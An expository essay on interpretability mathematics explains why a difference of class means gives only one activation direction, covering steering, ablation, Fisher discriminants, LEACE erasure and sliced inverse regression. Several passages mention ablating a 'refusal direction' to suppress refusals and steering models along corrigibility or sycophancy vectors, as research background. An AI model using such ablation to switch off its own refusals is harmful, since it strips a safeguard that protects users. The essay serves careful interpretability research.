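# Why a Difference of Means Between Two Classes Always Yields a Single Direction

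## Directions in model activations, and two different claims about them

The difference of means is a method for finding how a language model represents a concept internally. Researchers collect two sets of prompts, for instance harmful requests and harmless ones, and record the numbers that the model computes for each prompt. They average those numbers within each set and subtract one average from the other. Papers usually call the resulting vector the "direction" for the concept, such as a refusal direction or a truth direction. Two averages have only one difference, so the method yields a single direction however the model represents the concept. A statement such as "refusal has a single direction" can therefore mean at least two things, one much stronger than the other.

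### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. We can treat this list as a vector in a space with one axis per number. These spaces are large. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give 1,600 dimensions for GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards.

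Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running activation vector, the residual stream, that all the layers share. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a communication channel. The stream starts as the token's initial vector, and each component of each layer then reads the current vector, computes an output from it and adds that output back. Because the outputs add up, a component in an early layer can influence one many layers later. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that the shared space also makes it sensible to speak of one direction across the whole model, even if researchers computed it from a single layer.

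Here, a direction is a vector of length 1, so directions differ only in where they point. The dot product of an activation and a direction, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, measures how much of that direction the activation contains. A subspace consists of all the weighted sums of a given set of vectors. One nonzero vector gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane unless they lie on the same line through the origin. The rank of a collection of vectors is the number of independent vectors in it, meaning the fewest whose weighted sums can produce all the others. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank two because the third is the sum of the first two.

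### The mean-difference vector, steering and ablation

Call the two sets of inputs class A and class B, and write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for their average activations at some fixed layer and token position. The mean-difference vector (papers also write difference-in-means, DIM or DiM) is

$$r = \mu_A - \mu_B.$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and three prompts from class A gave (4, 1), (6, 3) and (5, 5), while three from class B gave (1, −3), (2, 1) and (3, −1). The class averages are (5, 3) and (2, −1), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the direction $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

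Most variants of the method give the same direction. If the prompts come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives exactly the difference of the averages. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) mentions subtracting the average of the full dataset from the average of class A when there is no matched class B. If a fraction p of that dataset belongs to class A and the rest to class B, the result is (1 − p)r, a shorter vector that points the same way.

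Having found r, researchers use it for two operations on a running model. Steering adds a multiple of it to an activation x:

$$x' = x + \alpha r,$$

where the number α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. (Some papers add a multiple of $\hat r$ instead, which only changes the scale of α.) Ablation removes the component of x along the direction, by subtracting the projection of x on r:

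$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

In the example, steering x = (2, 1) with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5). For ablation, the dot product of x with (0.6, 0.8) is 2, so the projection is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r. Ablation sends both class averages to the same point, (1.76, −1.32). Where the researcher intervenes, both operations move an activation only along the direction of r and leave every perpendicular component unchanged, but the effects on later layers can be more complicated.

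### From word vectors to refusal

Subtracting vectors to isolate a meaning is older than large language models. It became popular with word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, after researchers noticed that the vector for "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues applied the difference of means to images. They used about 200,000 photographs of faces labeled for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses, and for each attribute they subtracted the mean vector of the images without it from the mean vector of those with it. They warned that the method has trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, like heavy makeup and lipstick. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) used the steering formula in its present form, adding a multiple of a "smiling"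 vector to the vector of an unsmiling face.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for gender in a 300-dimensional word embedding. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and, unlike in the later procedures, kept the ten difference vectors separate. These vectors were not parallel, partly because words have several uses (one can "grandfather" a regulation, but not "grandmother" it). They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One component accounted for most of the variance, far more than the top component of ten random vectors would. This was evidence for a single dominant direction, because ten difference vectors can span up to ten dimensions and the analysis could have found several important ones. They still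 cautioned that in general "the gender subspace could be higher dimensional", and wrote their algorithms for subspaces of any size.

In 2023, researchers began using differences in activations to control language models. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model was writing, which made its text more positive. A vector from a single pair is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, one of which showed the behaviour of interest. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification), the larger of their two models gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering,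 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. In the same table, adding the vector for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

Averaging reduces noise, but it also hides how much the individual differences vary in direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this variation by checking how well each difference lines up with the averaged vector. A wide spread means that the vector averages differences that point in various directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues could see such a spread directly, but a researcher who keeps only r has no way to see it.

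Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the same formula on true and false statements. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it on harmful and harmless instructions. They found in 13 chat models that one direction was enough to suppress refusal or induce it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives the same formula but notes that it approximately isolates the target only if everything else about the inputs has a similar average in both groups.

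### Two claims under one description

Panickssery and colleagues wrote that averaging isolates "the direction" for a behaviour, which suggests that there is only one. Arditi and colleagues used stronger wording for refusal. Their title includes "a single direction", and their abstract states that "refusal is mediated by a one-dimensional subspace". Geometrically, the two phrases mean the same thing. Bolukbasi and colleagues had defined a subspace by k perpendicular unit vectors and noted that for k = 1 it is simply a direction. But "mediated" is a causal term, and Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of interventions.

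However, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 forum post by the same group, also describes its plots as strong evidence that "refusal is represented as a one-dimensional linear subspace". This is a claim about the representation, and the evidence for it was that the first principal component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts. That evidence seems too weak for the wording, because the first principal component of two well-separated clusters will tend to line up with the difference of their averages, even if each cluster has plenty of further structure. The post is careful elsewhere and disclaims any view on what the directions represent, but a reader could easily come away believing the stronger claim about the representation.

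The two readings are as follows.

The first claim is that changing a model's activations along one particular direction, and no other, is enough to switch the behaviour on or off.

Claim 2 is that the model's representation of the concept varies along only one direction, so if two inputs have the same component along that direction, the model encodes the same information about the concept for both.

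Claim 1 is that some line works. One successful intervention supports it, at least for the inputs tested, but doesn't show whether other lines would work as well. Claim 2 is a negative claim about all the remaining dimensions (1,599 of them in GPT-2-XL), so supporting it requires examining those dimensions. The vector r can't help with this, because computing it discards everything about the classes except their averages. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) formalizes this contrast for conceptors, which are matrices that keep the directions in which data vary and damp the others. A conceptor fitted only to the two averages keeps one axis, and variation within the classes off that axis adds more.

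Claim 2 fails for some concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. They call a representation multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into statistically independent parts, as a place's latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. If someone contrasts prompts about Monday with prompts about Thursday, the difference of means is still one vector, roughly a chord across the circle, and they couldn't infer from it that the circle exists.

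Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two claims for refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They report that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but that steering along any of them acts as a "shared one-dimensional control knob". On their account, Claim 1 is true of many directions at once, which is hard to reconcile with Claim 2.

### Three senses of "dimension"

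Claim 2 is less precise than it looks, because "the dimension of a concept" can refer to three different counts.

One way to count a class's directions uses subtypes, which are groups of inputs inside the class that have their own average activations. Refusals of harmful requests and refusals of unanswerable ones might be two subtypes of refusal. The count is the number of independent directions the subtype averages span, measured from the average of the other class. Joad and colleagues computed separate mean-difference vectors for 11 sets of prompts and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. If refusal were one-dimensional in this sense, the vectors would all lie along one line, apart from sampling noise.

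Another way to count directions is to ask how many one must keep to preserve all the information the activations contain about the label. Statisticians call the smallest subspace that preserves this information the central subspace. It need not contain r, the difference between the class averages, even when it is only a line. Marks and Tegmark describe a hypothetical case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. A linear probe, a classifier trained to read the label from the activations, then learns a direction tilted to avoid interference from the unrelated feature, so the best direction for reading the label differs from the line joining the averages.

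The remaining count is the number of directions that separately affect the model's behaviour. It depends on the readout, the function by which later layers turn an activation into behaviour, so we can determine it only by intervening. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, report several independent directions for refusal. They also point out that two perpendicular directions can still interact under intervention, so counting the perpendicular directions that affect behaviour isn't enough to show how many do so independently.

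The three counts can disagree even in a simple example. Let every class B activation be (0, 0), and let class A consist of two equally large subtypes, one at (4, 0) and the other at (0, 4). The subtype averages span two dimensions. But the sum of the two coordinates is 0 for class B and 4 for class A, so one direction carries all the information about the label. If the behaviour occurs whenever that sum exceeds 2, only that direction affects behaviour. If instead the behaviour occurs whenever either coordinate exceeds 3, each coordinate can trigger it separately, so two directions affect behaviour. The activations are the same under both rules, so r is (2, 2) in both cases.

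## Why two averages can give only one direction

Suppose each activation has three numbers. Class A contains two equally common subtypes, one with average activation (2, 0, 0) and the other with average (0, 2, 0). Class B has average (0, 0, 0). The average of class A is then (1, 1, 0), so the mean-difference vector r is also (1, 1, 0). The two subtypes lie in different directions from B, but the method returns one vector, which points at neither of them. More prompts would make the two averages more accurate, but their difference would still be a single vector.

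### The ceiling for two classes and for K classes

One might expect two averages to give two directions, since two vectors usually span a plane. But the position of the averages relative to the origin has nothing to do with how the classes differ. If we add the same vector to every activation in both classes, both averages move and r stays the same. So we should measure the averages from a point that moves with the data, and the natural choice is the average of all the activations together. Call it m, and let p be the fraction of the prompts that belong to class A, so that $m = p\,\mu_A + (1-p)\,\mu_B$. Then

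$$\mu_A - m = (1-p)\,r, \qquad \mu_B - m = -p\,r.$$

Both centred averages are multiples of r, so they lie on one line through the origin. Two classes therefore give at most one direction. If the averages coincide, r is the zero vector and the method returns no direction.

The same argument works for any number of classes. Suppose there are K of them, with $n_k$ prompts and average $\mu_k$ in class k, and N prompts overall. The centred averages satisfy

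$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(\mu_k - m) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\mu_k - Nm = 0,$$

because $n_k\mu_k$ is the sum of the activations in class k, and Nm is the sum of all of them. Anyone who knows K − 1 of the centred averages can therefore compute the remaining one, so the K vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. (Geometrically, two points always lie on a line, three on a plane, and so on.) Setting K = 2 gives one dimension. The proof assumes nothing about the model, the concept or the shape of the two clouds of activations, which is why getting a single direction tells us nothing about any of them.

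Statisticians know this ceiling from Fisher's discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s for finding the directions that best separate labeled groups. The method relies on the between-class scatter matrix,

$$S_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(\mu_k - m)(\mu_k - m)^\top,$$

whose rank is the number of independent centred averages. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019), a tutorial, derives the limit of K − 1 (or the number of dimensions of the data, if that is smaller) and tells the reader to ignore any further directions that the calculation returns. With two classes the matrix simplifies to

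$$S_B = \frac{n_A n_B}{N}\, r r^\top,$$

and every column of it is a multiple of r. Fisher's method also corrects for the spread within the classes, so its direction can differ from r, but with two classes it still has only one to offer.

Methods that use the covariance between activations and labels also give only one direction for two classes. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's activations, shows that each class contributes one column to the matrix of these covariances, equal to the class's centred average times the fraction of inputs in that class. With two classes, both columns are multiples of r.

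### Shuffled labels also return one vector

The method returns a vector even if the labels are meaningless. Suppose the sample has four prompts, one from each of A's two subtypes and two from B, and each prompt's activation equals the average of its group. There are six ways to label two of the four prompts "A". The correct labeling gives (1, 1, 0) and its reverse gives (−1, −1, 0). The other four labelings give (1, −1, 0) or (−1, 1, 0). All six vectors have the same length, so the output alone doesn't show which labeling is correct. In a large sample, a vector from shuffled labels would usually be short, because only sampling noise would separate the two averages, but a researcher who rescales it to length 1 can no longer see that it was short.

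Some researchers deliberately compute such vectors to compare with the real one. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes an audit that flips the sign of each pair's difference at random and then averages as usual. It warns that the resulting vector may still be geometrically related to the real direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) permutes the labels of the training items and refits with the same procedure at the same site, to check whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. These comparisons help test whether a vector reflects its labels, but they can't show that the concept has one dimension, because a difference of two class means gives at most one direction whether the labels are real or shuffled.

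### A mixed class gives a weighted average

Suppose class A consists of several subtypes, where subtype i makes up a fraction $w_i$ of the class and has average activation $a_i$. The average of the class is $\sum_i w_i a_i$, and since the fractions add up to 1,

$$r = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - \mu_B).$$

So the vector for the whole class is the weighted average of the vectors we would get by contrasting each subtype with B separately. In the example, r is half of (2, 0, 0) plus half of (0, 2, 0), and its cosine similarity with each is 0.71.

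The weights come from the dataset, not the model. If 90% of the class A prompts belong to the first subtype and 10% to the second, the difference becomes (1.8, 0.2, 0). Its cosine is 0.99 with the first subtype's vector and 0.11 with the second's, so it is almost perpendicular to the second. A researcher with this dataset would report a direction for A that is practically the direction for the more common subtype. Another researcher with a balanced dataset would report a direction about 39 degrees away from it, for the same concept in the same model. Subtypes can also cancel each other out. If their averages were (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) in equal shares, r would be zero, although every prompt in A might be easy to tell from every prompt in B.

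An average can also have a fairly high cosine with every vector in it, which makes the mixture harder to notice. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 11 refusal vectors of Joad and colleagues all had the same length and that every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.5, the middle of their typical range. They would span 11 dimensions, but their average would have a cosine of about 0.74 with each of them. Someone who compared the average with each of the 11 might well take this as confirmation that refusal has one direction.

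*Contrastive Projection* (2026) addresses a similar problem in contrasts between two single inputs, which it says rarely land "on a single axis". It names the concepts the difference might contain, builds a separate mean-difference vector for each, and measures how much of each the original difference carries. It then adds each component separately to measure its effect on the model's prediction. The researcher has to supply the list of concepts, because r alone doesn't determine how it should be split. The vector (1, 1, 0) could be the sum of two concepts at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), or one concept along the diagonal.

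### Why a second run finds nothing

Removing the first direction from the data and running the method again does not give a second direction. In the example, ablating r turns (2, 0, 0) into (1, −1, 0) and (0, 2, 0) into (−1, 1, 0), and leaves (0, 0, 0) unchanged. The average of class A is now (0, 0, 0), the same as that of class B, so the second run returns the zero vector. The classes still differ, since each subtype of A is about 1.41 away from the average of B, but the remaining difference is in the covariance.

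The same thing happens with any dataset. Ablation is a linear operation, so the average of the ablated activations is just the ablated average. The new difference is therefore

$$r - (r\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r = 0.$$

(With new prompts the second run would return a small nonzero vector, because of sampling noise.)

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, use this property to remove gender from word embeddings with as little damage as possible. They propose projecting out the difference between the class averages, which takes one projection for two classes and n − 1 for n classes. Linear classifiers then did about as badly as they did after an older method that needs 10 to 15 projections, but a non-linear classifier still reached 81.6% accuracy. *LEACE* explains the linear part of this result by proving that once all class averages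 coincide, no linear classifier trained on a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores its input. *MANCE* (2026) also starts with equal class averages and notes that a non-linear probe can still recover the concept from differences in variance.

The older method is iterative nullspace projection, from *Null It Out* (2020). It trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. Unlike the mean difference, this procedure returns many directions from two classes. The number of rounds need not equal the number of dimensions, because, as *Null It Out* says, several linear directions can often partially capture the same relation.

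However, I would not put much weight on the number of rounds, for a reason that follows from the theorems in *LEACE*.

With two classes, linear classifiers don't fail completely until the removed directions together span r. Until then, part of r remains. If a classifier in the example used (1, 0, 0), removing that direction would leave the average of class A at (0, 1, 0), which still differs from B, so another round would follow. The number of rounds is therefore how many steps the procedure took to cover one vector. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single mean projection followed by random projections had the same overall effects on the embedding space as the many rounds of the older method, which suggests that many of the extra directions had little to do with gender.

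Real activations show the same pattern as the two-subtype example. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied 78 English words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk". They computed the difference between the noun average and the verb average over all the words and removed that direction from every token. Then, for each word, they trained a linear probe to tell noun uses from verb uses. In Pythia 1.4B, the larger of the two models they probed, the probes reached an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 50% with shuffled labels. So individual words have their own noun–verb differences beyond the shared one, and averaging over all the words hides them.

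### More classes raise the ceiling

Getting more directions from averages requires more classes. Suppose the example has 50 prompts of each subtype and 100 from class B, and we label the subtypes separately. The overall average is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the centred averages are (1.5, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 1.5, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0). Any two of these are independent and determine the third, so the rank is 2, whereas the same activations gave rank 1 under two labels.

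Subclass discriminant analysis does this without hand-made labels. It runs a clustering algorithm on each class and treats the clusters as classes. *Dimension Reduction by Mutual Information Discriminant Analysis* (2012) presents it as a way to raise the rank of the scatter matrix, and *Incremental Fast Subclass Discriminant Analysis* (2020) adds that it relaxes the assumption that each class forms a single cluster.

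*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) lists the ordinary mean difference among its one-dimensional methods for language models and extends it to concepts with many values, such as animals or days of the week. The extended method computes the difference between every pair of class averages, stacks these vectors, and extracts the main directions with a singular value decomposition. Seven days give 21 pairwise differences, but these span at most six dimensions, since each is a difference of two centred averages. They can also span fewer. The circle that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week needs only two dimensions, and if all the averages lay on one line, their differences would span only one dimension, however many averages there were.

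With a third category, the direction also depends on which two classes are compared. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* distinguishes positive text minus negative text from positive text minus text without sentiment. A researcher could call either vector the sentiment direction, but they point the same way only if the three averages lie on one line, with the negative and no-sentiment averages on the same side of the positive one.

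The limit of K − 1 depends on each input having exactly one label. *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (Keith-Norambuena and Bekios-Calfa, 2026) shows that the constraint on the centred averages can fail when inputs carry different numbers of labels. Take four inputs: one at (1, 0) with only label 1, one at (0, 1) with only label 2, one at (1, 1) with both, and one at (0, 0) with neither. The averages for the two labels, measured from the overall average, are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), so two labels give two dimensions. A binary contrast still gives only one direction, because every prompt belongs to exactly one of the two classes.

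The experiments of Houghton and colleagues show how directly a study's design sets the ceiling. Besides the real words, they built an artificial language with 60 word forms, each of which could appear in four classes. They split the average activation for each combination into an overall average, an effect of the form, an effect of the class, and an interaction, meaning whatever is specific to that form in that class. There are 60 × 4 = 240 combinations. The overall average accounts for one dimension, the forms for at most 59 and the classes for at most three, which leaves

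$$(60-1)(4-1) = 177$$

for the interaction. With nouns and verbs there are only two classes, and they note that the class effect then spans a single direction. The change from three possible class dimensions to one comes entirely from the number of classes.

In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) generalize the mean difference with self-organizing maps, which summarize a cloud of points by a chosen number of units. A single unit settles arbitrarily close to the class average, and using more units yields more directions.

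### One vector for each layer and position

In a two-class study, the researcher can choose where to take the averages. The formula for r applies to one layer and one token position, so each combination gives its own vector. A model with 32 layers and five candidate positions would give 160 vectors. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for example, uses the last token before the model gives its answer. It also assigns prompts to classes by the model's own predictions instead of the correct answers, which can change both averages and therefore r.

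In a study of this kind, researchers usually select one direction from many candidates, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, so "the" direction is partly the result of that selection. But the other candidates aren't evidence of further dimensions. If the vectors from layers 10 and 20 point in different directions, the concept may still occupy one dimension at each layer, and the layers between may have changed its direction. Counting the concept's dimensions at layer 10 requires several vectors from that layer, and the difference between two averages gives only one.

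Some other methods can return several directions, but researchers keep only the first. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a variant that takes the differences within matched pairs, subtracts their average from each, and keeps the first principal component. If the pairs in the example have differences (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), this variant returns the direction of (1, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to the mean difference. With more pairs, the same analysis could also return a second and a third component, unlike the mean difference.

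## What the one direction captures and what it leaves out

How much information about a label lies along r depends on the kind of predictor used. A linear predictor trained in the usual way gains nothing from the activations once r is removed from them. For other predictors, r may hold only part of the information, or none of it, because two classes can differ greatly and still have the same average.

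### Equal averages leave a linear predictor nothing to use

A linear predictor gives each activation x a score $b + w\cdot x$. Training adjusts b and w to minimize the average loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Common losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the score, so the loss at the average of several scores is no larger than the average of their losses (Jensen's inequality). This inequality is the key step in the *LEACE* proof that, when the class averages are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

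To see why, take any linear predictor and write L(s, k) for the loss of the score s on an input from class k. The average score in that class is $b + w\cdot\mu_k$, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + w\cdot X,\,k)\,\big|\,\text{class } k\big] \;\ge\; L(b + w\cdot\mu_k,\,k).$$

If every class has mean m, the overall mean, the right-hand side is L(b + w·m, k), the loss of a predictor with constant score b + w·m. The linear predictor's average loss over the classes is therefore no lower than that constant predictor's, and so no lower than the best constant predictor's.

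The converse also holds. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs belongs to class A. Under cross-entropy, the best constant predictor gives A the probability p for every input. At that predictor, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is $-p(1-p)\,r$, so if r is nonzero, a small step of w along r lowers the loss.

With two classes, one projection is therefore enough to remove everything that such a predictor can use, at least on the data that supplied the averages. *LEACE* shows that a linear map P, with or without a constant shift, achieves this if and only if it sends r to zero. Ablation qualifies, which is why the single mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues works, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary. The map that changes them least in mean square has a simple form for two classes. If the activations have an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it is

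$$x' = x - \frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-m)}{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}\; r.$$

This map also moves activations only along $r$, but how far it moves each one depends on the activation's component along $\Sigma^{-1}r$, which gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. *LEACE* used this map to remove gender from the representations of biographies in BERT, an older language model, and the accuracy of a classifier predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

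Models also seem to rely on the information in class averages. In another experiment, *LEACE* erased the differences between the averages for parts of speech (nouns, verbs and so on) before every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

### A useless predictor by loss can still be right 75% of the time

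The theorem applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not one. In the two-subtype example, ablating r left A's subtypes at (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) and class B at the origin. A rule that classifies an input as A whenever x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1 gets all of B and half of A right, so its accuracy is 75% if the classes are equally common.

There is no contradiction, because the rule has a high loss. If we use x₁ − x₂ − 1 as the score, the subtypes of A get scores of 1 and −3, and B gets −1. The expected cross-entropy is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for the constant predictor, mostly because the score of −3 assigns a high probability to the wrong class. Training would shrink the weights to zero, and the researcher would see a probe at chance level.

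The gap can be much larger. With the 90/10 split from earlier, ablation leaves the common subtype 0.22 to one side of B and the rare one 1.99 to the other. A threshold between B and the common subtype classifies 95% of balanced cases correctly, provided the noise is small compared with 0.22. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal averages don't prevent correct ranking either. In this example, a linear score would rank the A input above the B input in 90% of pairs.

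Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and attribute it to outliers that pull the average away from most of the points. They propose using the Tukey median instead, a central point for which any half-space containing it also contains many of the data points. With n points in d dimensions, every such half-space contains at least n/(d + 1) of them. After the projection, any linear classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the smaller of these counts for the two classes. But for 7,500 points per class in 300 dimensions, this guarantees only 25 mistakes. They also prove that for some datasets no single projection can force more than on the order of n/d mistakes.

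Non-linear predictors can do better still. In the balanced example after ablation, (x₁ − x₂)² is 4 for every A input and 0 for every B input, so it identifies the class perfectly. Erasing the linear information can also make the remaining class information easier to extract. In a blog post, EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind *LEACE*, describes a variant of the method that uses each input's true label. For balanced classes, it shifts A inputs by −r/2 and B inputs by r/2. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the shifted data often predicted the label better than networks trained on the original data.

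### Why r is a safe direction to steer along

A researcher who steers a model usually doesn't know how its later layers use the concept. In a second post, EleutherAI argues that the mean difference is the best choice in this situation. The argument assumes that later layers compute a linear score β·x + α for some concept of the model's own, which may not match the researcher's labels exactly (labels for truth, for instance, may contain human misconceptions). The score only has to predict the researcher's labels better than a constant does, under a convex loss that never increases as the score moves towards the correct class.

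It follows that β·r, the average score of class A minus that of class B, is positive. If it were zero or negative, a constant score would do at least as well, contrary to the assumption. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each score by its class average would not raise the loss. Replacing both class averages by the overall average would not raise it either, because A's score would rise or stay the same and B's would fall or stay the same. Conversely, any β with β·r > 0 satisfies the assumption after suitable rescaling and shifting.

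Adding a unit vector u to an activation changes the score by β·u. If u points along r, the change is positive for every β that satisfies the assumption. For any other u, the change is negative for some such β. In the example, steering along (1, 0, 0), towards one subtype, would lower the score for a readout with β proportional to (−1, 2, 0), even though β·r is positive.

The argument guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, since β·r can be positive but tiny. If the researcher knew β, steering along it would have the largest effect. The argument also barely constrains the readout β, which could point anywhere within 90 degrees of r. And it assumes the readout is linear, so it doesn't apply to a model that produces the behaviour when either of two coordinates is large.

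### Differences that the averages miss

Keeping only r discards differences in spread between the classes, as well as subtypes. If both classes are centred on the origin, but A has variance 9 along some axis and B has variance 1, then r is zero, even though inputs far out on that axis almost certainly belong to A.

The label may also depend on a combination of two features, as in an XOR layout. Suppose class A has points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the features agree, and class B has points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where they disagree. Both averages are (0, 0), so their difference is zero. The product x₁x₂ gives the label exactly, but neither coordinate alone carries any information about it.

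The difference r can also be zero when a concept is circular. Suppose the concept has six values spaced evenly around a circle, and the labels alternate, with A at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and B at 60, 180 and 300. Each class forms an equilateral triangle around the centre, so both means lie at the centre and r is zero.

When a concept has ordered grades, the direction depends on which grades the researcher puts in each class. For example, five grades of severity might lie on a curve at (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). Contrasting the top two grades with the bottom two gives r = (3, 0). Contrasting the two extremes with the three middle grades gives r = (0, 3.33), which is perpendicular to the first direction. Neither contrast shows that the grades lie on a curve.

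Differences inside subgroups can survive as well. He and colleagues study medical images with two labels, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and whether the patient has a chest tube. Patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a tube. Let $\beta_0$ be the fraction of patients with a collapsed lung among those with a tube, minus the same fraction among those without. If the tube made no difference to the average within either diagnosis, the overall mean difference for the tube would be

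$$\beta_0\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average representations with and without a collapsed lung. Projection makes the overall difference zero. With $\beta_0$ above zero, this means that either the two diagnoses now have the same average, or the tube still shifts the average within at least one diagnosis. In their experiments with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes of faces, the erased attribute remained readable within groups for every model. Their alternative removes the mean difference within each group, which for two groups means up to two directions. Prompts could behave similarly if, for example, harmful requests were more common in some topics than in others.

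### The central subspace

A method that loses no information about the label has to find the whole central subspace. Shin, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Principal weighted support vector machines for sufficient dimension reduction in binary classification*, define it through conditional independence. A subspace S is sufficient if, once we know the projection of X onto S, the rest of X gives no further information about the label Y:

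$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid P_S X.$$

The central subspace is the intersection of all sufficient subspaces, and under mild conditions it is itself sufficient.

In the example, the three groups so far were exact points, and x₁ + x₂ is 2 for all of A and 0 for B, so one direction was enough. Real activations vary. Add normal noise with variance 1 in every direction, and the odds of A against B for balanced classes become

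$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{2x_1-2} + e^{2x_2-2}\right).$$

No single weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ determines the odds. At (1, 1, 0) the odds are 1, while at (2, 0, 0) they are about 3.8, even though both points have the same component along r. The central subspace is therefore the plane of the first two coordinates, and r spans only one line in it.

Collecting only yes-or-no labels can reduce the number of directions left to find. In *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) restate the result that cutting a graded label into two values gives a central subspace that lies inside the original one, so the two-valued label never needs a direction that the graded label didn't.

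### Sliced inverse regression needs more than two slices

The best-known method for estimating this subspace closely resembles the mean difference. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, assumes that an outcome y depends on the inputs x only through K unknown weighted sums, though that dependence can take any form. Ordinary regression predicts y from x, which is hard when x has many dimensions. Li instead estimates how the average of x changes with y, which is easier because each coordinate of x can be handled separately.

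The procedure has five steps:

1. Standardize the inputs, so that they have average zero and variance 1 in every direction.
2. Divide the range of y into H slices, for example the lowest tenth of outcomes, the next tenth and so on.
3. Average the standardized inputs in each slice.
4. Run a principal component analysis on the slice averages, weighted by the number of inputs in each slice, and keep the top K components.
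5. Convert these components back to the original scale.

Sliced inverse regression works if the expected value of any other weighted sum of the inputs, given the K relevant sums, is a linear function of those K sums. Normally distributed inputs satisfy this linearity condition. Li proves that under this condition the standardized slice averages lie in the central subspace (up to sampling error), so the directions in which they vary belong to that subspace.

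In one simulation with 10 inputs and 400 observations, the outcome was x₁(x₁ + x₂ + 1) plus noise, so the true subspace was a plane. With ten slices, the squared correlation with the plane averaged 0.92 for the first estimated direction and 0.80 for the second. Doubling the noise lowered these to 0.89 and 0.55. Using 5 or 20 slices made little difference, but two slices could not have recovered the plane. For the five grades on a bend, five slices also recover both dimensions, while two recover only one.

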